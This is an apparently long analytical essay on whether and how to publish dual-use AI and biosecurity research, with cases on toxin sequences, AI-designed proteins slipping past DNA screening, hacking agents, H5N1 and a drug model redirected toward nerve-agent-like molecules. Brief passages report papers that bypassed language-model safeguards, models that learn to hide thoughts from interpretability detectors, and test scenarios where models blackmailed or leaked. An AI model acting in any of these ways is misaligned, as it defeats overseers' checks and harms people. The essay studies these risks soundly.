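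Scientists normally put the genetic sequence of a new toxin in a public database. After consulting US government agencies, the California researchers withheld it until an effective antitoxin existed. They still published the discovery, so doctors and health officials were warned about the toxin.

Withholding the sequence was a good decision given what the researchers knew. The possible harm was severe, and there was apparently no treatment. Only a few laboratories could use the sequence to develop an antitoxin, and the researchers could have shared it with them privately.

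But an effective antitoxin already existed. In 2015 a team led by Susan Maslanka at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid, with parts resembling types A and F. In the team's tests, existing type A antitoxins completely eliminated its toxic effects. These included the type A antitoxins in the combined products doctors already used for botulism, so the condition for releasing the sequence had been met from the start, although nobody knew it.

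The original caution was not foolish, but the error shows that a decision to delay publication can depend on a single test. When the reason for a delay is the claim that no countermeasure works, a second laboratory should test the existing ones as early as possible. Secrecy makes this harder because fewer people have the material needed to find a mistake.

### Proteins that evaded DNA screening

DNA synthesis companies make genes to order, and many use software to check whether a customer is ordering something dangerous. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used AI to design altered versions of the poison ricin on a computer, then tested whether the screening software would recognize their genes. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that nearly all of the potentially harmful sequences passed.

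The team treated the result like a "zero-day", a software flaw not yet known to the people responsible for fixing it. The confidential work on a fix took 10 months, and the team extended the test to 72 proteins and about 76,000 variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. According to an article quoted by Schneier (2025) in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*, two of the four screening programs did fairly well from the start, one had mixed results and one let most variants through. The makers of three of the four programs issued updates.

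The published detection rates count different things:

| Stage | What the figure covers | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| First test, 2023 | Altered versions of ricin | Almost none |
| Larger test, before the patch | One of the weaker programs, all variants | About 23 percent |
| After the patch | Average across programs, all variants | 72 percent |
| After the patch | Average across programs, variants more likely to work | 97 percent |

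The 23 and 72 percent figures come from Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, and the 97 percent figure comes from the team's December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The 23 percent figure describes a single program and the 97 percent figure is an average for a more dangerous subset of variants, so they do not show that the patch raised detection from 23 to 97 percent. The 97 percent figure is the most relevant to safety, since a variant that does not work as a poison is harmless even if the software misses it.

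That figure still depends on computer predictions of which variants would work, since the team made none of the proteins. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall says that laboratory work would be an important check on such predictions, but that treaties on biological weapons might prohibit it. *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) reports tests that partly avoided this problem by using harmless proteins as stand-ins. The tests showed that common design tools from early 2024 were not yet powerful enough to rewrite a given protein reliably. The gap in screening was real, but people trying to misuse the tools would probably have gained less from it than the first detection rates suggested.

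Most of Shevlane and Dafoe's questions have favorable answers in this case. The companies apparently did not know about the weakness, they had the expertise to fix it, and a better version of their software could catch most of the dangerous variants. The design tools were open source, so someone else could have found the same weakness. The team could also contact the main defenders privately, which would be impossible if the defenders were everyone who trusts a familiar voice.

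The patch has held up so far. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the four programs would still catch the altered genes if a customer ordered them in short pieces. Two caught them robustly without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. The team warns that current screening works by detecting resemblance to known threats, so it would fail if AI could design working proteins that barely resembled them. Software that predicts what a protein does might catch such proteins, but none is ready for use.

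Schneier expects AI's ability to design something deadly to advance faster than the ability to detect it. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at the synthesis company Twist Bioscience, is more reassuring. He told Michigan Public that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in 10 years, and that the number of people really attempting misuse "may be very close to zero". This is useful evidence that N, the number of capable and willing actors, is small, but it is not conclusive, because Twist can't refer an order that its software failed to flag.

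A more immediate weakness is that screening is voluntary, so the patch does nothing at a company that doesn't screen. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) notes that some companies sell benchtop machines that let a laboratory turn a design into a protein without an outside supplier. In GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, signatories including the heads of major AI companies ask US lawmakers to require screening of both orders and equipment.

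Microsoft says some of the people it consulted wanted full transparency so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint. Under the tiered system it chose, approved researchers sign agreements that include nondisclosure terms. Microsoft also gave the nonprofit that runs the system an endowment to keep it going. This matters for defenders because someone writing new screening software in 2035 may need the test data long after the original researchers have stopped working on the project.

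### Papers on AI agents that hack

Few papers on offensive AI put as much work into helping defenders as into developing attacks. The 2026 version of *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 54 papers that introduce AI agents for penetration testing (attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses). These agents can use language models to choose and carry out attacks on their own, so a criminal could use one against somebody else's network.

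Of the 54 papers, 31 (57 percent) acknowledged that their work was dual-use, but only eight (15 percent) reported a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito count restricting access to the code for security reasons as a countermeasure, so the 15 percent figure overstates how many papers gave defenders something to use. Only 7 percent offered advice specific to attacks by language models, and another 24 percent gave general advice, such as making systems more secure.

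In 91 percent of the papers, the researchers described precautions for their own experiments, such as isolating the agent or having a person approve its commands. These precautions protect against accidents during the experiment, but they don't protect the public from a criminal who downloads the agent and removes them. The researchers released the code for at least 39 percent of the papers.

Nine papers used a way around a language model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the company that made the model. This is the most surprising finding, because reporting a bypass takes little effort and may let the company fix it for everyone. The company should at least hear about a bypass before it is published.

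Papers outside the 15 percent could still help defenders. A hospital could use a penetration-testing agent to find its own flaws before criminals do, and many of the papers cited a shortage of human testers as a reason for the work. Most of the agents also used well-known attacks, against which ordinary security measures help. Happe and Cito measured what papers reported, so they may have missed private warnings to vendors. But a reviewer told only that a tool "helps defenders" still needs to know which defenders will run it and whether they can fix the flaws it finds.

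Six leading security conferences had ethics requirements in 2026 and reserved the right to reject papers that did not comply. One of them, USENIX Security, requires authors to describe mitigations or list the risks they have left unmitigated. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms without preventing any.

### Making the estimate

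A reviewer can estimate much of this factor by asking four practical questions:

- Does a fix exist today? The best evidence is a test of the paper's technique against current defenses, preferably by someone other than the authors. A promised fix deserves less credit than a working one.
- Who has to install it? It could be one company, a few dozen suppliers, every hospital or everyone with a telephone.
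- How long will that take? The vendor may know how quickly customers installed earlier updates. Even when a fix exists, installing it can take months, as with the newer encryption standards that OpenAI and Anthropic are moving to.
- Can the authors tell defenders first? They need a contact who can act on the warning and keep it secret.

The answers can change the result a great deal. In the invented example, the paper adds 100 expected casualties a year for two years. Suppose a fix completely protects whoever installs it, defenders install it at a steady pace for a year and then stop, and attackers choose their targets at random. Suppose also that the authors delay publication to give defenders a head start, that nobody leaks or discovers the result in the meantime, and that the two years start at publication.

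| Final coverage of the fix | When defenders learn of it | Expected extra casualties |
|---|---|---|
| No fix exists | At publication | 200 |
| Everyone | At publication | 50 |
| Everyone | Six months before publication | About 13 |
| 60 percent | At publication | 110 |
| 60 percent | A year before publication | 80 |

With full coverage, a six-month head start removes three-quarters of the remaining harm, because half the targets are already safe on publication day and the rest soon will be. With 60 percent coverage, even a year's head start leaves 80 expected casualties, and a longer one would not protect the people who never install the fix. In that case, the reviewer would do better to ask how to raise coverage or whether part of the paper should stay private.

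Attackers often don't choose targets or suppliers at random. A patch on one hospital's computers protects that hospital even if its neighbor does nothing. But DNA screening works by denying attackers a supplier, and an attacker turned away by one company can try the next. Screening by 60 percent of companies could therefore prevent far less than 60 percent of the harm. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a report from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that roughly 80 percent of commercial suppliers have to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. It adds that screening can work well below full coverage as long as attackers don't know which companies do it. For a countermeasure of this kind, reviewers should ask how easily an attacker could find someone who hasn't adopted it.

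Private warnings are much harder when the defenders are scattered. Researchers can contact a few software makers privately, but they can't do the same for everyone who might be fooled by a cloned voice, so publicity may be the only way to reach the people at risk. That is a reason to publish the warning, which can be done without publishing a working tool. Michigan Public describes a team that asked an AI system for molecules resembling nerve agents and got 40,000 in less than six hours. The team had no patch to offer, but it published the warning without releasing the chemical structures.

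## Faster AI progress as a harm to be weighed

A paper can worry a reviewer because it speeds up AI in general, even if it is useless to criminals. Suppose a university group finds a way to train language models with half the usual computing power. No particular attack becomes easier, so the formula for expected extra harm gives a figure near zero. But every large developer could have its next model sooner, which would leave less time to work out how to keep that model under control. The main biosecurity criteria don't cover this kind of harm.

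Acceleration is a harm only if all of these are true:

- Future AI systems could do enormous damage if they arrive before people know how to control them.
- Safety researchers would make good use of extra time.
- Other developers would not soon have found the result themselves.
- The extra time is worth more than getting the benefits of advanced AI sooner.

People disagree most about the value of getting those benefits sooner. Predictions about very fast progress include both the end of most cancers and human extinction, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. A reviewer who thinks extinction very unlikely should count acceleration as a benefit. Studying the paper under review won't settle whether acceleration is good, so an organization that uses this criterion has to take a position beforehand.

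Some researchers also say they need more capable models to study the worst dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, answer that many neglected safety problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can rely on everyone else to advance capabilities. This is good advice for someone choosing a project, but a weaker argument for slowing everyone down, because then nobody would supply the better models.

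### Measuring a gain in computing power

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compare techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would give the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure it again with the technique added.
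3. Estimate the compute, C′, that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 100 units of compute scores 60 percent on a mathematics test, and the technique raises its score to 70 percent. If a model without the technique would need 500 units to score 70 percent, the gain is a factor of 5 (500 ÷ 100).

Asking a model to reason step by step produced a gain of more than 9 on many tests. Training on human instructions and preferences produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. A large gain on one task can therefore be weak evidence of general progress. Most of the techniques were also cheap, typically adding less than 1 percent to the cost of training, so many people could use them.

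To turn a gain into time, a reviewer needs to know how fast the field is moving anyway. Epoch AI multiplies training compute by the efficiency that better algorithms and data provide, and calls the result effective compute. The time a paper saves is then roughly:

Months saved = 12 × log(gain) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Estimates of efficiency vary much more:

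- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts it at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.
- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about sixfold.
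- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, measures how quickly it gets cheaper to match an existing level of capability.

Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Combined with 4.1-fold growth in compute, its three figures give these times:

| Compute-equivalent gain | Efficiency grows twofold a year | Tenfold | Fiftyfold |
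|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17 days | 9 days | 7 days |
| 2 | 4.0 months | 2.2 months | 1.6 months |
| 5 | 9.2 months | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |

The faster the field moves, the less time each gain saves.

These times are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, because they are based on the assumptions that every leading developer adopts the technique, that it helps with all tasks, and that nobody else would have found it. If another group would have published the technique six months later, publishing it now does little to bring forward a milestone five years away, unless researchers use those six months to discover something else.

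### Whether one paper matters

Most papers probably speed up AI progress very little. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small language models one at a time and found that most gave a gain of less than 2x. Together the improvements gave a gain of 7.9x, compared with the 21.7x predicted by multiplying their separate gains. A reviewer who multiplies the gains that papers report will therefore overestimate their combined effect.

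A few papers contribute a great deal to AI progress. The switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together accounted for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the progress that one team could reconstruct. This figure is rough because it is extrapolated from small experiments to models trained with about 100,000 times as much compute.

Small tests alone could have led reviewers to underrate the transformer. Its advantage over the older design was about 6-fold in the smallest comparison that Epoch AI quotes, and 26-fold with 30 times as much compute. Reviewers should therefore ask for tests at several sizes, and worry more about a gain that grows with scale than about one that starts larger but stays constant.

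*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models and found that compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Between early 2023 and late 2024, improvements shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. Over roughly the same period, the compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold.

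Better methods mattered much more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. An efficiency paper may therefore widen access to existing abilities more than it speeds up the development of the most powerful models. Wider access could also be dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that governments could monitor large computing clusters, but that this would stop working if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

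### Safety papers that also improve capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the side effects of safety research on general AI abilities "capabilities externalities". Their checklist for authors includes these questions, here shortened:

- How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities?
- How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks?
- Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
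- Does it help with general goals such as efficiency, reasoning, planning or helpfulness?
- In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill?
- Does it advance safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities?

They tried the checklist on a method that trains image classifiers to resist deliberately altered pictures. The method makes the classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures and costs more, so it clearly favors safety. For their own paper on moral behavior in text games, they disclosed that they had modified a popular software library to run GPT-2 faster, but they judged the effect small because other tools offered similar speedups.

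Four of these questions offer only a box to tick, which doesn't record the size of an effect, and "helpfulness" and "efficiency" could describe almost any useful paper. Their better advice is for researchers to measure a method's effect on a safety test and a standard capability test, and show that safety improved more.

That requires a safety test that measures something other than capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), to which Hendrycks and Mazeika contributed, checked whether common safety tests do. It combined each model's scores on 12 general tests into one capability score, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

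| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
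| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on around half the safety tests it examined closely tracked models' general capability. A company could improve its scores on those tests just by training a bigger model and present this as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

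These correlations give a reviewer only a reason for caution, because they come from comparing different models and don't show what a technique does to any one of them. A method can raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making the model better at anything else. The reviewer would learn more by testing the same model with and without the method and calculating a compute-equivalent gain on several general tests.

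Later studies suggest that even the warning depends on how researchers score a test and which models they include. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which models judge whether records of AI agents' behavior are unsafe. Its correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 when they scored accuracy on both safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they scored only the safe ones. That second correlation had been 0.85 when they included only nine models. In fictional scenarios where models could blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse.

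*PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relationship between general capability and safe behavior (a correlation of about 0.10). It measured capability with a popular ranking based on users' votes, which Ren and colleagues had examined as a test of alignment. If researchers can't agree whether a test measures capability or alignment, a reviewer shouldn't rely on how a paper labels it.

### The dispute over interpretability

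Interpretability research is hard to judge because understanding a network helps people both check it and improve it. In April 2023, the forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* collected researchers' opinions on publishing work that tries to identify the mechanisms inside a network. The post identified two capabilities papers that had drawn on Anthropic's interpretability work, but judged that such work had otherwise led to very few capability gains.

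Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wanted to publish most interpretability research. He would consider whether a result directly helps capabilities researchers, but thought that tracking indirect effects was too difficult and would paralyze the field. Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods make a network easier to understand but worse at its task, which is an extra reason to publish them. Nate Soares would have preferred a large community that shared its findings internally and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares mainly wanted people to keep acknowledging the tradeoff.

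Much of the disagreement is about what interpretability's lack of past harm shows. One contributor argued that interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was still bad at explaining networks, and that tools good enough to make AI safe would also make it much more powerful. If so, the lack of past harm is not evidence that the next breakthrough will be harmless. Nanda also expected interpretability's effects on safety and capabilities to grow together, but thought it far better on balance than most capabilities work.

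The post recommends matching the audience to the project. Researchers would first show a fundamental insight about how networks work to a few trusted people. They could be more relaxed about sharing tools that only detect what a network represents, and worry very little about publishing further examples of a known mechanism. This seems right, although the researchers most excited about an insight may be the worst judges of how fundamental it is.

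By 2026, the company Goodfire was using interpretability to change models as well as to study them. On February 5 that year, it published an essay on guiding training with interpretability, and six days later it published research on using interpretability to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. A model that hallucinates less is both safer and more useful, so this work counts as both safety and capabilities research. Nanda had predicted in 2023 that steering models with interpretability would easily improve capabilities and alignment together.

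The post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* discusses another danger, which is that if developers penalize a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought, the model may learn to have the same thought in a form the detector misses. Goodfire instead chooses which parts of a training update to apply, and the post leaves open whether this avoids the problem. A reviewer of a paper on a new detector should therefore consider whether publication would lead developers to train against the detector and make it unreliable.

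### Research on automating AI research

A paper that helps AI systems do AI research is the hardest current case, because a compute-equivalent gain describes a one-time improvement, while this kind of paper could speed up all later progress. If it made the whole field advance 10 percent faster from now on, a milestone three years away would arrive about three months early, and one ten years away about 11 months early. By Epoch AI's best guess, a one-time doubling of efficiency would bring either milestone forward by 2.2 months.

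Faster progress could also compound, because AI systems that are better at research would produce better AI, which would do research faster still. Whether this continues depends on how much extra progress the extra research effort produces. Epoch AI describes a measure of this return in which values above 1 lead to an explosion, and existing estimates fall on both sides of 1. A reviewer therefore can't say whether such a paper would speed up AI progress by months or help start such an explosion.

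Computing power may limit how much automated research speeds up AI progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. If that remains true, a paper on automated research would speed up a university group much less than a company with huge data centers.

A system that automates AI research could also automate safety research, as its developers will usually point out. But doubling the speed of both capabilities and safety research would still leave safety worse off, because regulators and outside evaluators would work at their old pace. The reviewer should ask for evidence that the system helps with safety tasks in particular. A paper that only measures how well existing systems do research is a better candidate for publication, since it warns people about the speedup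 and adds less to it.

### What withholding costs, and who profits

Withholding a paper also slows the safety researchers who would have used it. Suppose publishing an interpretability method would save them three months of work and bring powerful AI one month closer, a net gain of two months. Sharing it privately might save them two and a half months and bring powerful AI only a week closer, which is slightly better. But if private sharing left out the researchers who would have used the method best, and the saving fell to one and a half months, publishing would be better.

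The 2023 post partly supports private sharing, because it predicts that most of the direct benefit will come from a small community. A commenter replied that spreading the work helps safety more in relative terms, because so many fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities. This argument is strongest for methods that newcomers can extend and weakest for an insight that a large company could use directly in its next model.

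The criterion also suits companies that want to keep their methods secret. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, so those methods can be worth a lot of money. One way to test a company's motive is to check whether it uses the withheld method itself. If it does, secrecy slows its rivals while its own models keep improving. Withholding the method may still reduce acceleration overall, but the company should have to show that its lead makes the outcome safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it highly dubious that anyone can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field.

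Casper suggested that people who work on risky methods should have no stake in the resulting profits. Hardly anyone would meet this condition at companies that pay their staff partly in shares.

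## Ideas versus working instructions

Reviewers who are reluctant to suppress a whole paper often settle for publishing the general insight and withholding the details that make it work. This compromise is based on the assumption that the insight is mainly useful for warning defenders and informing other scientists, while the details are mainly useful for misuse. But other scientists also need the details to check whether the insight is true.

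### Six steps from idea to tool

The authors of the imaginary paper on voice imitation could stop at any of six steps:

| Step | What they would publish | What it adds for a misuser | What it adds for a researcher checking the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A few seconds of speech are enough to copy a voice | A reason to try | Almost nothing |
| Approach | The general kind of model that does it | Fewer dead ends | A way to judge whether the claim is plausible |
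| Full method | Every stage of building and training the model | A plan that a skilled team can follow | A chance to repeat the work |
| Settings | The exact quantities and training schedule | Less trial and error | A fair test, since a failure now counts against the claim |
| Code | The programs themselves | Little need for programming skill | A way to find mistakes in the original work |
| Finished tool | A website that copies voices | No need for any skill | A quick look at the results, but not at how they arise |

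Shevlane and Dafoe call one relevant factor "sufficiency". In extreme cases, a publication contains everything someone needs to cause harm. In other cases, they would also need to invest heavily in resources and further knowledge.

Reviewers usually let a paper describe its approach but not the full method, which other researchers need to check the claims. It would often be better to start at the bottom of the table, with the finished tool, and withhold only as much as necessary. A finished tool gives the least skilled misusers the most help, and a scientist learns little from it that the code wouldn't show. Withholding the settings does much more harm to science, because if another team tries the method and fails, nobody can tell whether the claim is false or the team chose the wrong settings.

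### The H5N1 papers

In the fall of 2011, the US government asked the NSABB, its biosecurity advisory board, to review two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands had submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. Both teams had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

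Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. The board thought public health officials needed to be warned that it could, but that the details would let others make such a virus. It advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the information needed to repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a review of the field. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority over publication.

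The board had never recommended this before. In 2005 it had supported open publication of research on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus.

The journals' editors agreed to consider redacted versions, but only if flu researchers and the officials who track outbreaks could get the full details some other way. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) says that the US government tried to set up secure access for them but had not found a way by the following March. A February meeting at the World Health Organization led to a letter from 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries who wanted full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths*.

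The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full. By 12 votes to 6, it recommended publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides:

| Issue | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in the near term | Unlikely, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Possible with Fouchier's data, because those viruses appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain |
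| Tracking the virus | Knowing the mutations might improve surveillance and vaccine planning | Natural viruses might evolve differently, so watching for these mutations could be a distraction |
| Other countries | Redaction could damage cooperation against pandemics | Cooperation is essential, but the benefits would probably not arrive soon |

All 18 voting members could read the full manuscripts, but they disagreed about what Fouchier's virus could do. Reviewers with access to the full text of a redacted AI paper may likewise disagree about whether its details amount to working instructions.

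The board kept the rule and still wanted Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would enable someone to make a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne among mammals. The majority had changed its mind about whether the manuscript already contained such information.

Ken Berns, a board member, gave a more practical explanation. He said redaction couldn't work because there was no good international way to get the details to the people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. Both explanations are probably true. The practical problem is easier to solve, and the nonprofit that vets access to Microsoft's protein data is roughly what the board lacked in 2012.

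Redaction would also have hindered experts less than amateurs. According to the NSABB, both teams used well-known techniques, so a skilled virologist who read only the conclusions would have known what to aim for and broadly how to start. Fouchier had also described the result at a conference in September 2011, before the board gave its advice.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. That November, the board proposed four signs that H5N1 research might need a restricted form of release:

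- It produces a strain that spreads more easily, causes worse disease or is more dangerous in some comparable way, with a risk of substantial harm.
- The harm could occur in the near term.
- Countermeasures are missing, limited or vulnerable.
- Misuse would require little or no further information, and only skills and materials that are readily accessible.

The last sign combines how complete the instructions are with how many people could use them, and AI reviewers should also consider these together. Complete instructions are less dangerous when few people can follow them, and missing steps offer less protection when many people can fill them in. The board left open whether a paper had to show all four signs, and thought that a single sign could sometimes be decisive. It took the 12 to 6 vote as evidence that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

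### A drug-discovery model turned toward poisons

The team that used an AI system to generate 40,000 molecules resembling nerve agents worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina that uses AI to look for new drugs. In 2020 the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to talk about how someone might misuse such software. To find out, Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had the company's model search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them.

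Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that using a drug discovery model to design toxic molecules took only some simple programming and a 2015 Mac. Some of the molecules were known chemical weapons, and many were new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic than the nerve agent VX. The team did not make or test any of them, or check whether anyone could make the new ones.

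The team published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, with two arms control experts as coauthors. It withheld the new molecules and details of the approach, although the journal's reviewers could see those details. Ekins writes in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the team had already been careful about what it shared, and that the journal and reviewers then asked it to remove much of the remaining detail. They did so even though the data and software were widely available. The company later refused emailed requests for the molecules.

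Some critics thought the paper proved too little. Ekins mentions commentators who saw limited value in molecules that nobody had made. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation might be premature without evidence that the technology could readily help someone develop a weapon.

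Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, add that methods for making traditional chemical weapons are already known and partly published, and that following them would be easier than working out how to make something new. Their assessment is fairly candid, since one of them also coauthored the 2022 commentary.

Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe thought they were right to stop once they had demonstrated a potential threat. In later slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins noted that publishing had increased engagement with the problem, but asked, "should it have even happened?"

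The case for publishing seems stronger. The team briefed the White House on its findings, and the warning reached a field where few people had thought about misuse. Withholding the molecules took almost nothing away from the warning, because it did not depend on any particular one. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the demonstration established how easily someone could redirect such a model, not that the molecules were toxic.

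Withholding the method probably achieved less. The sentence that explained the danger also revealed the approach, and a competent team with similar software could have worked out much of the rest. Readers could not check the most alarming claim, that many of the molecules would be more toxic than VX. Reviewers who saw the withheld details could examine the calculations, but they had no laboratory results either.

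### Why written methods often fail

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection fits a long line of research on tacit knowledge, or practical know-how. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None of the scientists he interviewed had built a working one from published articles alone. Those who succeeded had been in touch with a laboratory that already had one, though such contact was sometimes not enough.

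Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995. The United States tested its first atomic bomb less than three years after setting up the Manhattan Project. Britain took more than five years after deciding to build a bomb in January 1947, although British scientists had worked on the American project and everyone knew that a bomb was possible. Britain also had much less money, so the comparison is only rough.

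Early fears about a technology can fade for similar reasons. Brackmann and colleagues recall worries that 3D printing would let people get around export controls on equipment for making chemical and biological weapons. By 2022 the technology had not developed the way people feared.

Tacit knowledge matters in AI too. In 2019 the computer scientist Edward Raff reported that he had tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code and had succeeded with 63.5 percent. When he wrote to authors with questions, he reproduced 85 percent of the papers whose authors replied and 4 percent of those whose authors did not. Authors may be more willing to answer questions about sound papers, but the gap is so large that the details missing from the papers probably mattered.

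This research supports only half of the usual rule. If people often fail even with a full method, then an idea alone is even safer. But the method is also less dangerous than it looks, so redacting it prevents less harm. It still helps some people, mostly experts who already have the skills. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, a Swiss laboratory had a reconstructed virus 33 days after the genetic data became public.

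### What it is worth to know that something works

Announcing that a method exists, even without explaining it, can change what other people do. Suppose a search for a new method costs $1 million, and success would be worth $3 million to a criminal group. If the group thinks the search has a 20 percent chance of success, its expected return is $600,000, which is less than the cost, so it won't search. Once someone announces that the method exists, the group might raise its estimate to 90 percent. The expected return is then $2.7 million, and the search looks worthwhile although the group has learned nothing about how the method works.

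OpenAI made an announcement of this kind in September 2024, when it introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that the model improved with more training and more time to think. OpenAI kept the full method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and a paper on how it worked.

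DeepSeek may have started before OpenAI's announcement, so nobody can say how much time the announcement saved. But any laboratory that had doubted the approach now knew it was worth the money. For a paper that could cause harm mainly by speeding up AI development, the general insight may therefore be the most hazardous part.

### AI agents that implement papers

The rule also assumes that turning a description into working code takes time and skill. *PaperBench* (April 2025), by an OpenAI team led by Giulio Starace, was the first large measurement of how well AI agents can do this. The agents had to reproduce 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code, and the team graded them on 8,316 small tasks. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 percent on average. On three of the papers, people who had or were working toward doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4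 percent after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6 percent.

Agents soon did better at writing the code. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Hong Kong reported that their system, DeepCode, scored 73.5 percent on an easier version of the test, which grades the code without running it. OpenAI's o1 had scored about 43 percent on that version in April. On the three papers that people had also attempted, DeepCode scored 75.9 percent and the best human attempts scored 72.4 percent. The underlying models have improved a great deal in the year since, so a reviewer should expect current agents to do better.

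The PaperBench agents received complete papers, with clarifications that the authors had helped prepare. The scores therefore measure how well an agent turns a full method into code, not whether it could reconstruct a method that reviewers had removed. Code that looks right may also fail when run, and the early agents lost most of their points at that stage.

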